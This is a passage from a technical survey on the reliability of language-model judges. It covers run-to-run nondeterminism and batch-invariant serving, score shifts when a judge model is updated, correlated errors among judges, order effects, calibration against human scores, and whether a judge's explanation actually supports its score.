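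They also suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive a reply is. A researcher who can see a judge's token probabilities could look for stories whose two most likely scores are nearly tied, without running the judge again. The expected rating is much less sensitive to small changes in these probabilities. If the probability of a 4 rises from 0.50 to 0.53 and that of a 3 falls by the same amount, the expected rating rises by only 0.03, whereas the greedy score can jump by a whole point.

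### Why longer replies vary more

A judge that writes a critique before its score has many more chances to reach a near-tie. Assume, for illustration, a 0.05% chance at each token that two runs diverge. If the reply is only a one-token score, the runs will match in 99.95% of cases. With a 400-token critique, the chance that they diverge somewhere is 1 − 0.9995⁴⁰⁰, or 18%. With 4,000 tokens of reasoning, it is 86%. In practice, the risk is concentrated at the points where the model could easily have continued in another way.

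Thinking Machines Lab's best-known experiment shows how much long texts can differ between runs. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It received 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 texts and "New York City" in the other eight. Most of the 80 versions must therefore come from later differences among the 992.

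Once two replies differ by a token, they rarely match again, because every later token depends on the text before it. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time through a Llama model with eight billion parameters, then ran them again on a server handling six requests per second. The two versions of a reply usually matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first different token, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

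However, replies with different wording can still give the same answer. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of traffic, using SGLang with its standard settings. The table shows how many problems had replies or final answers that differed between levels.

| Model | Text changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
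| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Neither model's overall accuracy moved by more than about 0.3 percentage points, so comparing only the wording would greatly overstate how often the answer changes. But a mathematics problem has one correct answer, and different chains of reasoning can reach it. A judge rating a story may have no such reason to arrive at the same rating when one run happens to start its critique with the weak ending and another does not.

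### Software that gives the same result in any batch

A computation is batch-invariant if a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests are processed with it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor, so that they always add the numbers for a request in the same order. For example, a kernel that has to split a sum of 1,000 terms always uses three pieces of 256 terms and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces to suit the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

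The fixed order is slower because it rules out some of the fastest ways to divide the work. On a smaller model, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown for a deterministic mode that SGLang's developers built on the same kernels. Its two fastest versions took 34% longer than normal on average, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's. In one check, 50 trials of the same prompt produced 18 different outputs without the deterministic mode and only one with it.

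The slowdown is harder to justify when only a few requests need to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues measured a server that handled 11 requests at once and produced 931 tokens per second. When one request required a deterministic result, SGLang had to use the slower kernels for all 11, and the rate fell to 415.

Their own system, LLM-42, leaves the fast kernels in place and checks the results. It generates a run of tokens in the normal way, then recomputes them in a group of fixed size so that the order of addition is always the same. If the two versions match, it releases the tokens to the user. If they don't, it keeps the matching tokens and the first corrected one, discards the rest and continues from there. Only requests that need a repeatable result go through the check. In the test where one request in 11 needed it, the server produced 911 tokens per second, almost as many as normal.

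*CoRun* (2026) also keeps most of the fast kernels. Most such kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the batch shape stays the same, so the system pads batches to a fixed size.

By November 2026, the slowdown from making every request repeatable had fallen much further. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that control the choice of kernel and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. In tests on four graphics processors, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Detent was also faster than LLM-42 at answering live requests, even when LLM-42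 made only 2% of them repeatable. LLM-42 was slightly faster at processing long documents in bulk when few requests had to be repeatable.

Detent gives matching results only on the same hardware and with the same tuned values. Another team that retunes it for different traffic may get different text, so the record of software and hardware should include these values.

A team that runs its own judge can turn on a deterministic mode in standard software. In vLLM this takes one setting, although vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as in beta and warns that it may reduce speed. The verified models include large ones such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. vLLM at first supported the mode only on Nvidia's H100 and B200 generations of processors, but has since added older Nvidia processors and some from AMD and Intel.

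A team evaluating a few hundred stories could probably avoid special kernels by restarting the server before each evaluation and sending the stories one at a time in the same order. Gond and colleagues reject this for busy servers because it wastes most of the processor's capacity, but that matters less for a small evaluation. Users of hosted judges can't change the kernels or restart the server. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing a seed usually cannot remove these effects when another company controls the servers.

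### How much the scores change

Some hosted judges vary very little between runs at temperature zero. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how well models' completions of unfinished sentences fitted human values, on a scale from 0 to 10. To check the judge, they had it score 100 completions three times at temperature zero, and it gave 94% the same score each time. The intraclass correlation was 0.977, and the standard deviation of a completion's three scores averaged 0.09 points.

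The choice of judge mattered far more. GPT-4.1-mini's scores for the same completions differed from Claude Haiku 4.5's by an average of 2.27 points, and alpha between the two judges was 0.627. Some of Claude Haiku 4.5's consistency may come from the material, since 39% of its scores were either 0 or 10. A judge is less likely to be nearly tied between two scores when a completion is plainly harmful or harmless.

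Other judges change their verdicts much more often. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare ten models' answers with those of an older GPT-4 model on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. Each judge made every comparison ten times at temperature zero, writing an explanation before each verdict. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge disagreed.

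| Judge | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% |

Gemini gave the same verdict in every run on about seven in eight comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed roughly 40% of the time, which is what near-ties would produce. Gemini's top one, top three and top five models were the same in every run, although some models in the middle changed places. With the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

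The difficulty of the comparisons also affects these rates. In an earlier trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared two Gemini models on 80 prompts, and two runs disagreed 2.9% of the time, about 20 times as often as in the main experiment. The verdict format also differed between the trial and the main experiment, so the closeness of the two models may not fully explain the higher rate.

Ayyagari did not isolate the cause of the changes. Batch effects are a likely cause, but the platform may also have sent requests to different types of hardware. It may have returned some stored replies instead of running the judge again, in which case the true rates of change would be higher.

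Two studies of marking suggest that whether a judge repeats its marks depends as much on the task as on the judge. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) ran a judge five times at temperature zero on 1,151 physics questions. Between 89% and 93% received the same mark every time, depending on whether the judge saw a correct solution, a false one or none. For essays marked out of 20, only about 10% of the marks stayed the same. The essay runs came from two companies hosting the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so differences between their equipment may have added to the variation. Essays also leave more room for judgment, and a 20-point scale makes an exact match less likely.

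*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) measured the self-agreement of LLM judges on Thai bar-exam essays over three runs at temperature zero. Alpha was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. All three values are high, but they come from only 15 items.

Results labelled "temperature zero" may include some random sampling, because some models don't accept that setting. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, ran such models at their default temperature and marked the results with an asterisk. Without such a note, readers would attribute variation from sampling to the computer's arithmetic.

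### The case against determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that identical output is the wrong goal, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply and reducing these to a single reply hides how uncertain the model is. They report that models which seem perfectly reliable in one deterministic run often fail when the wording of the prompt changes. Some harmful replies also appear only when researchers sample many times, so a single run underestimates the risk. When a model acts as a judge, a single run can likewise make a near-tie look as certain as a clear decision.

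Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means every run gives exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means the possible outputs keep the same frequencies, even though individual runs differ. Semantic stability means the meaning or the final result stays the same when the wording changes. They want developers to aim for the second and third. A judge that gives a story a 4 in about 60% of runs both this month and next is reproducible in the second sense.

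The objection applies to reporting one greedy score per text, but much less to batch-invariant software, because a deterministic computer can still sample. Hydari and Iqbal compare this to a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to explore many possible outcomes but can be repeated exactly from the same seed. A researcher who records the seeds can publish the whole spread of a judge's scores and still let others reproduce each one. When Xin and colleagues replayed 512 replies at temperature 1 under different traffic, Detent reproduced all of them exactly. SGLang's deterministic mode passed a similar test only if every request in the batch used ordinary sampling. A single greedy request in the batch was enough to change the results.

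Batch effects are also a poor measure of a judge's uncertainty. Suppose a judge gives a 4 with a probability of 60% and a 3 with 40%. Rounding seldom changes the probabilities enough to reverse their order, so if the judge writes only a score, almost every greedy run will return a 4, and the judge will look certain. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the score may change with server traffic, but we can learn little about the model's probabilities from how often it changes. Joshi and colleagues accept this distinction, since they want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty and not "uncontrolled numeric noise". Batch-invariant software removes that noise, so the spread of scores from different seeds comes from the model's probabilities.

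## New model versions and errors that repetition leaves in place

Batch-invariant software keeps a judge's scores repeatable only while the model stays the same. When a provider replaces the model, scores can change much more than they would from rounding or random sampling. Even without a new version, a judge that always returns the same score may be repeating the same mistake. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured both problems in language models with checks that educational researchers have long used on human markers.

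### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba mark 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 1,000 points, 200 for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a 2012 competition in automated marking, and came with scores from two trained raters. All the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Each model scored every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7 and returned only numbers, with no reasoning beforehand. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. The audit took about 110,000 calls and cost about $460.

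On the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and the correlations for all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure how severe a judge is, so a school that chose its judge by correlation could pick either model without noticing that far fewer students would pass with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

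On each of the four English tasks, the average scores of the two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Scores from 11 judges will naturally spread more widely than scores from two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' were still about 8 to 15 times as large. Rewording the Portuguese instructions left the order of the judges from lenient to severe almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.89), but rewording the English ones changed it considerably (0.56).

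The human scores for ENEM come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and each essay has one score with no record of who gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points more severe than these websites, but the websites may be lenient. The 219-point spread between judges does not depend on the human scores. Unreliable human scores also lower every judge's correlation with them. The English tasks have a second rater, whose correlation with the first shows what is achievable. That correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.77, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the best judges.

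Two of Sunkavalli's other tests found less than expected. In the first, Sunkavalli checked whether correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with people, by estimating each judge's severity on half the essays, subtracting it from the scores on the other half and ranking the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and random corrections could produce reversals of up to about 0.107. The test gives no evidence that severity misleads someone who is only choosing between judges, though it could have missed smaller effects.

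The second concerned halo, the tendency of an overall impression to influence separate marks for, say, grammar and argument. In the planned comparison, judges seemed at least as prone to halo as trained raters, but the comparison was between Portuguese essays and English ones. When Sunkavalli had the judges and raters score the same English essays on the same criteria, one of the two raters showed at least as much halo as any judge.

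### What a new version changes

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models, four from the same product line and one from successive generations of Llama. For each pair, the table shows how the average ENEM score changed and how closely each model's scores agreed with the human scores. The two measures of agreement are correlation and weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large differences more than small ones.

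| Change of model | Shift in average score | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.32, 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 | 0.36, 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 | 0.18, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.38, 0.38 |

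All five shifts are too large to attribute to chance. Sunkavalli randomly reversed the sign of the differences between versions many times, each time recording the largest shift in any of the five pairs. Each real shift exceeded 99% of the recorded shifts.

A user could not predict the next shift from this pattern, since Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much more severe in the next. If a school marked one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with 4.6, the average would fall by 133 points, about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores, even if both years' students wrote equally well.

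Sunkavalli predicted that new versions would change severity but not agreement with people, so users who monitored only agreement would miss the change. The results refuted this. Weighted kappa clearly moved in four of the five pairs, and the fifth was inconclusive. But correlation hardly changed in any pair, so anyone who monitored only correlation would have missed even the fall of 133 points.

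These are shifts in what users of one platform received, so they combine the effects of new model weights with those of any changes to the serving software. Separating the two would require models with downloadable weights.

The audit lost one judge between the Portuguese and English rounds, when the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and blocked access for accounts like Sunkavalli's. Sunkavalli noticed because every judge regularly rescored a separate set of 12 essays at temperature zero, and all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed. The English results therefore cover only 11 judges.

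### What averaging leaves unchanged

Every judge scored every ENEM essay several times, so Sunkavalli could split the variance of the total scores by source. Standard deviations, the square roots of the variances, are easier to read because they are in exam points.

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Essay question | 836 | 29 |
| Quality of the essay, as the judges see it | 13,716 | 117 |
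| Severity of the judge | 4,048 | 64 |
| Judge's severity on a particular question | 245 | 16 |
| Judge's opinion of a particular essay | 3,471 | 59 |
| Repeated calls to the same judge | 1,877 | 43 |

If a user calls one judge 20 times on the same essay and averages the scores, the standard deviation of the repeat noise falls from 43 points to 43/√20, or about 10. Averaging doesn't reduce the judge's other two errors, because all 20 scores come from the same judge. Its general severity still has a standard deviation of 64 points. Its tendency to score that particular essay higher or lower than other judges do, beyond its general severity, still has a standard deviation of 59 points.

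Averaging repeated calls reduces the total error only slightly. The last four variances in the table add up to 9,641, so a single score typically lies 98 points from the average that all such judges would give the essay. Averaging 20 calls reduces the last variance from 1,877 to 94 and the typical distance to 89 points. An unlimited number of calls would reduce the distance only to 88 points.

A judge's overall severity cancels out when the same judge compares two essays, but its bias for or against each particular essay does not, and that bias causes more error than the variation between repeated judgments.

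Lowering the temperature also reduces only the repeat noise. At temperature zero, between 38% and 100% of that noise disappeared, depending on the judge, but the judges' average scores moved by no more than nine points, so a severe judge remained about as severe. Repeatability was already good at a temperature of 0.7. With a single call, differences between essays accounted for at least 80% of the variance in a judge's scores for nine of the 12 judges. The other three needed two calls to reach that level.

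Good repeatability did not make the judges as accurate as people. Sunkavalli compared each judge's scores with a trained rater's, using a second trained rater as the benchmark. The best judge was at least as close as the second rater on one of the four English tasks, with a typical error of 2.63 points against 2.74 between the raters. On another task, its error was 3.54 points against 1.88 between the raters.

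### Why 20 samples are not 20 raters

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much English teachers enjoy a story and asks 20 of them. One rates harshly, another dislikes the genre and a third is tired, but if the researcher recruited them fairly, these differences tend to cancel. Their average rating approaches that of all English teachers, and the spread of their ratings shows how far off that average might be.

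The average of 20 scores from a model judge is an estimate of that model's average score. Anything the model learned to overvalue or overlook affects all 20, much as a teacher's biases would if a researcher could ask the same teacher 20 times and erase the teacher's memory after each answer. A margin of error calculated from the scores may be very narrow, but it covers only the uncertainty about the model's average. It doesn't measure how far that average is from the ratings that people or another model would give the story.

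A formula from survey statistics expresses the difference as a number of independent opinions. If n scores have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. In Sunkavalli's data, everything except the repeat noise is common to all runs of one judge on one essay. That is 7,764 of the 9,641 units of variance, so ρ is 0.81. Twenty runs are then worth 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.81), or about 1.2 independent judges.

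Using different models helps, but each added model helps less than an independent judge would, because different models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, formed ten judges by giving five small open models two different prompts each, and had them choose between answers in labeled pairs. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

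Three stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies did not make the errors less correlated. Three Gemini models, all from Google, had a lower error correlation of 0.42 on the same pairs.

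Dependence among judges' votes can make a weak result look strong. In repeated samples of 100 pairs from one category, a test that treated every judge's vote as independent evidence gave a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair only once. In 28% of the samples, only the first test gave a significant difference.

People share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on three data sets with labels from 100 people per item. The nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. The human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8, so their errors also overlapped, but less than the models' did. Part of this difference arises because the correct label was whichever one most of the same annotators had chosen.

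There is also no reason to expect the average of many models to approach the average of many people. Sunkavalli's 12 model judges together averaged 88 points below the human scores on ENEM. Adding more models of the same kind would make the estimate of that gap more precise but would not close it.

### Consistent verdicts that are wrong

A judge can repeat nearly all its verdicts even when many of them depend on the order of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero and collected about 541,000 judgments. They repeated many of the comparisons three to five times and also swapped the two answers. The table gives results for six judges on JudgeBench, one of their data sets, which has objectively correct verdicts. It includes each judge's agreement with those verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level.

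| Judge | Self-agreement (alpha) | Verdict changed with the order | Agreement with correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.915 | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 0.606 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |

Qwen 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost identical self-agreement, but swapping the order of the two answers changed Qwen's verdict on more than a third of the pairs and Gemini's on one in fifty. When a judge gives different verdicts on the same two answers, at most one can be correct, so at least 18% of Qwen's verdicts must be wrong. A researcher can calculate this minimum without knowing the correct verdicts. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited reasoning in the models that normally reason before answering, so those judges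 might do better with full reasoning.

A judge that does well on one kind of comparison may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench.

Changing the temperature does not remove the effect of order. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, showing every pair in both orders. They tested two Qwen 3 models as judges at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. When all six answers came from the same model, which made them hard to tell apart, the smaller judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 37.8% or 37.9% of the pairs at every temperature. The larger judge did so on 40.5% to 41.5%. If random sampling had caused many of these inconsistencies, they should have become more common as the temperature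 rose.

Graduate students were also inconsistent, giving conflicting verdicts on 33.2% of such pairs, compared with 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge. But different students saw the two orders of a pair, so the human figure includes ordinary disagreement between people.

Some published figures for order effects are too high because of how researchers read the verdict. Some use a quick method that relies only on the probabilities for the first token of the reply, even if the judge would have started with an explanation. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs on which a judge did not begin with a verdict. The verdict changed with the order on 89.7% of these pairs when it was read from the first token, and on 47.5% when the judge could finish its reply. Feng, Wang and colleagues asked for an explanation followed by a verdict,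 so their main results avoid this problem.

A judge can also give scores that conflict with its own comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B rate answers individually from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. The ratings and comparisons conflicted in 23.3% of cases, including those where the judge preferred one of two equally rated answers. Using expected ratings on a finer scale reduced this to 14.9%.

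In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) reports a small experiment that directly compared repeatability with human opinion. Nine people rated 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model on a scale of 0 to 100, and two language-model judges running on a local computer rated each answer three times.

| | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
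| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score, in either direction | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score above the human average | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama was the more repeatable judge but the less accurate one, and its scores for mathematics answers had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.026). The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either judge's did with the human scores, so a researcher who used one judge to check the other would have been too confident in both.

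The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, so disagreement among them does not explain these results. That correlation is remarkably high for ratings of open-ended answers, perhaps partly because bad answers from such a weak model were easy to spot. The judges are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

### Rescoring anchor items

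The simplest protection against version changes is to have the judge rescore a fixed set of texts, called anchor items, on a schedule and after every announced update. The researcher compares each new score with the old score for the same text, so differences in quality between texts don't affect the comparison.

With 20 anchor essays and scores averaged over three calls for each, Sunkavalli's test detected four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time and raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. It needed about 100 essays to reliably detect the smallest shift, the 19-point fall between the two versions of Claude Opus, because a new version does not change every essay's score by the same amount. If the changes have a standard deviation of 50 points, which is near the low end of what Sunkavalli observed, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 points. A 19-point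 shift is less than twice that and could easily be chance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5 points.

Anchor items need no human scores, but the researcher has to save the old results before the provider withdraws the old model. A change in the anchor scores doesn't show which version was closer to the truth. Researchers can also monitor the judge's agreement with people, but this requires human scores and was less sensitive. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point fall in 77% of trials, and it would not have shown whether the judge had become more lenient or more severe.

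### Calibrating a judge on human scores

Researchers can use human scores for the anchor items to correct the judge. The basic method adds the difference between the human average and the judge's average to every later score. On ENEM, the judges' typical error (root mean square) was 191 points before correction, 167 after calibration on 10 essays, 162 after 30 and 160 after 100. Stretching or compressing the judge's scale as well reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained because a correction for overall severity cannot fix the judge's errors on individual essays. The measured error also includes errors in the human scores.

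Calibration helps much more when essays are judged against a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays in the collection when the human scores would have passed them. Calibration on 100 essays cut these errors to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

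Calibrating each version separately almost eliminated the false 133-point decline between the two Sonnet models. The remaining gap averaged 0.1 points, although a single calibration could be off by up to about 13 points.

A correction for a judge's severity may hold only for the task it was estimated on. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall ENEM score instead of five separate ones, the changes in the judges' severity ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. A constant correction also fails if severity depends on essay quality. On two of the four English tasks, judges were relatively generous to weak essays and severe on strong ones, but on a third they did the opposite.

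Calibration also assumes that the human scores are worth matching. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that researchers often ask people and judges different questions. SummEval's raters saw several summaries at once and scored fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. In one later experiment, the judge used a scale from 1 to 3 that also covered spelling and word choice. In another, the judge had to choose the more fluent of two summaries, with no definition of fluency. A judge that disagrees with the human scores under those conditions isn't necessarily wrong, and calibration would move its scores towards the answer to a different question.

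### Combining several judges

A panel of different models can cancel some errors peculiar to one model, but shared errors limit the gain. On one of Kohli's data sets, independent judges with the same individual accuracy as the panel's members would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. On the other two data sets, the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, even with access to the correct labels.

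Feng, Wang and colleagues found panels somewhat more useful for reducing the effect of order. A panel of three weaker models gave 13% fewer inconsistent verdicts than its best member on easy pairs, but only 4% fewer on hard ones. Inconsistency fell by 16% when a judge wrote its criteria once for each question and reused them for every pair.

Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more independent without necessarily making its verdicts more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six stronger ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to being equivalent to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok.

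### Statistical correction for judge error

If a judge only passes or fails texts, a researcher can estimate its error rates on a small sample with human labels and correct the overall result. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this idea to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Let t be the share of bad answers that the judge flags and f the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is r, the judge will flag a share of

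f + (t − f)r

of all answers. Suppose it flags 90% of bad answers and 20% of good ones. If it flags 34% of a large collection, the true failure rate is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 20%.

However, t and f are themselves estimates. Suppose the researcher has 100 human labels, 25 for bad answers and 75 for good ones, and the judge then labels 10,000 more answers. The variance formula in *Noisy but Valid* gives the corrected failure rate a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points. The 100 human labels alone would give 4.3 points, so adding this judge's verdicts makes the estimate worse. If the judge instead flagged 95% of bad answers and only 5% of good ones, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points. In both cases, almost all the uncertainty comes from the small human sample, and having the judge label another 10,000 answers would hardly reduce it.

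Methods that combine the human labels and the judge's verdicts more efficiently can do better, as some did in the experiments in *Noisy but Valid*. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when the judge is no better than the model under test, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

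## Whether the explanation agrees with the score

A sample of human labels can show how often a judge is wrong, but not what went wrong with a particular text. The judge's written explanation seems to provide that information and is easy to request. How much a reader can learn from it depends on four properties, which do not always occur together.

### Four properties of an explanation

Score–explanation agreement means that the explanation supports the score given with it. If a judge gives a story 2 out of 5 but calls it lively, well organised and free of errors, the explanation doesn't support the score, and a reader can tell without seeing the story. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it names what caused the score. Its wording is repeatable if the judge writes the same thing when scoring the same text again.

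Suppose a judge always prefers the longer of two news summaries but writes that the longer one is more accurate. The explanation agrees with the verdict, because accuracy is a good reason to prefer a summary. It is also plausible, at least to a reader who doesn't check the facts. But it is unfaithful, since the judge would have chosen the same summary even if its facts had been wrong. A researcher can't detect this from the reply alone and has to change the input, for example by shortening the summary or attaching a misleading label to it, and see whether the verdict changes.

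If the same judge wrote that it chose the summary for its length, the explanation would be faithful and agree with the verdict, but most readers would consider length a poor reason. Someone who picked judges by how convincing their explanations were would prefer the invented explanation to the true one.

A repeatable explanation can be unfaithful too. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant software, the judge in this example would praise the longer summary's accuracy in identical words every time. Conversely, a judge might give a story a 3 in two runs and blame the ending in one and the dialogue in the other. Both faults may have lowered the score, so the different reasons don't prove either explanation false. But a reader who sees only one run gets an incomplete account. Wording changes far more often than results do, as Xin and colleagues found with mathematics problems.

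Plausibility depends on the reader as well as the text. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) had people and language models rate the plausibility of answers to everyday questions, with and without a model's arguments for or against each answer. Arguments in favour tended to raise the ratings, and arguments against wrong answers lowered ratings that were already low. If fluent arguments for either side can change a reader's judgment, the reader's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

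### Score first or explanation first

An explanation can influence the score only if it comes first, because each token depends only on the text before it. Let x be everything the judge receives, s its score and e its explanation. If the score comes first, the probability of the whole reply is

P(s | x) × P(e | x, s)

and if the explanation comes first, it is

P(e | x) × P(s | x, e)

In the first formula, the probability of the score doesn't depend on the explanation, so a program could cut the reply off before the explanation without changing the score.

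In the second formula, the explanation can influence the score but doesn't determine it. The judge's input still includes the original text and instructions. The judge can describe a serious error and then give a high score, because nothing in the calculation forces the probability of a high score to zero. An explanation that comes first may therefore have caused the score, but the order alone doesn't show that it did.

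The request for an explanation is part of x, so it can change the score even when the explanation comes after the score. Many newer models also write out some reasoning before their visible reply. Even a score at the start of such a reply therefore follows a long stretch of reasoning, which the explanation after the score may or may not reflect.

### What asking for an explanation does to the score

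In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) tested four ways of asking ChatGPT for a rating. The "score only" prompt told ChatGPT to reply with only a number. The "free text" prompt asked, for example, how coherent a summary was on a scale of 1 to 5, without restricting the reply. The third prompt asked for a rating followed by an explanation, and the fourth asked for an analysis followed by a rating. ChatGPT rated the news summaries in SummEval, and Chiang and Lee averaged 20 replies for each rating. The table shows the correlations with human ratings.

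| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Writing an analysis before the score might improve the score by giving the model more to base it on. Writing an explanation after the score raised the correlation for coherence from 0.344 to 0.557, though the reason is less clear. Chiang and Lee conjecture that when ChatGPT has to explain its rating, it tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to the ones people give.

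The free-text results suggest that part of the improvement came simply from no longer demanding a bare number. The free-text prompt didn't ask for an explanation, and most of the replies contained only a number. The prompt still produced more than half of the gain on coherence and all of it on consistency and fluency. Relevance was the only criterion on which asking for an explanation helped and the free-text prompt didn't, as the conjecture would predict.

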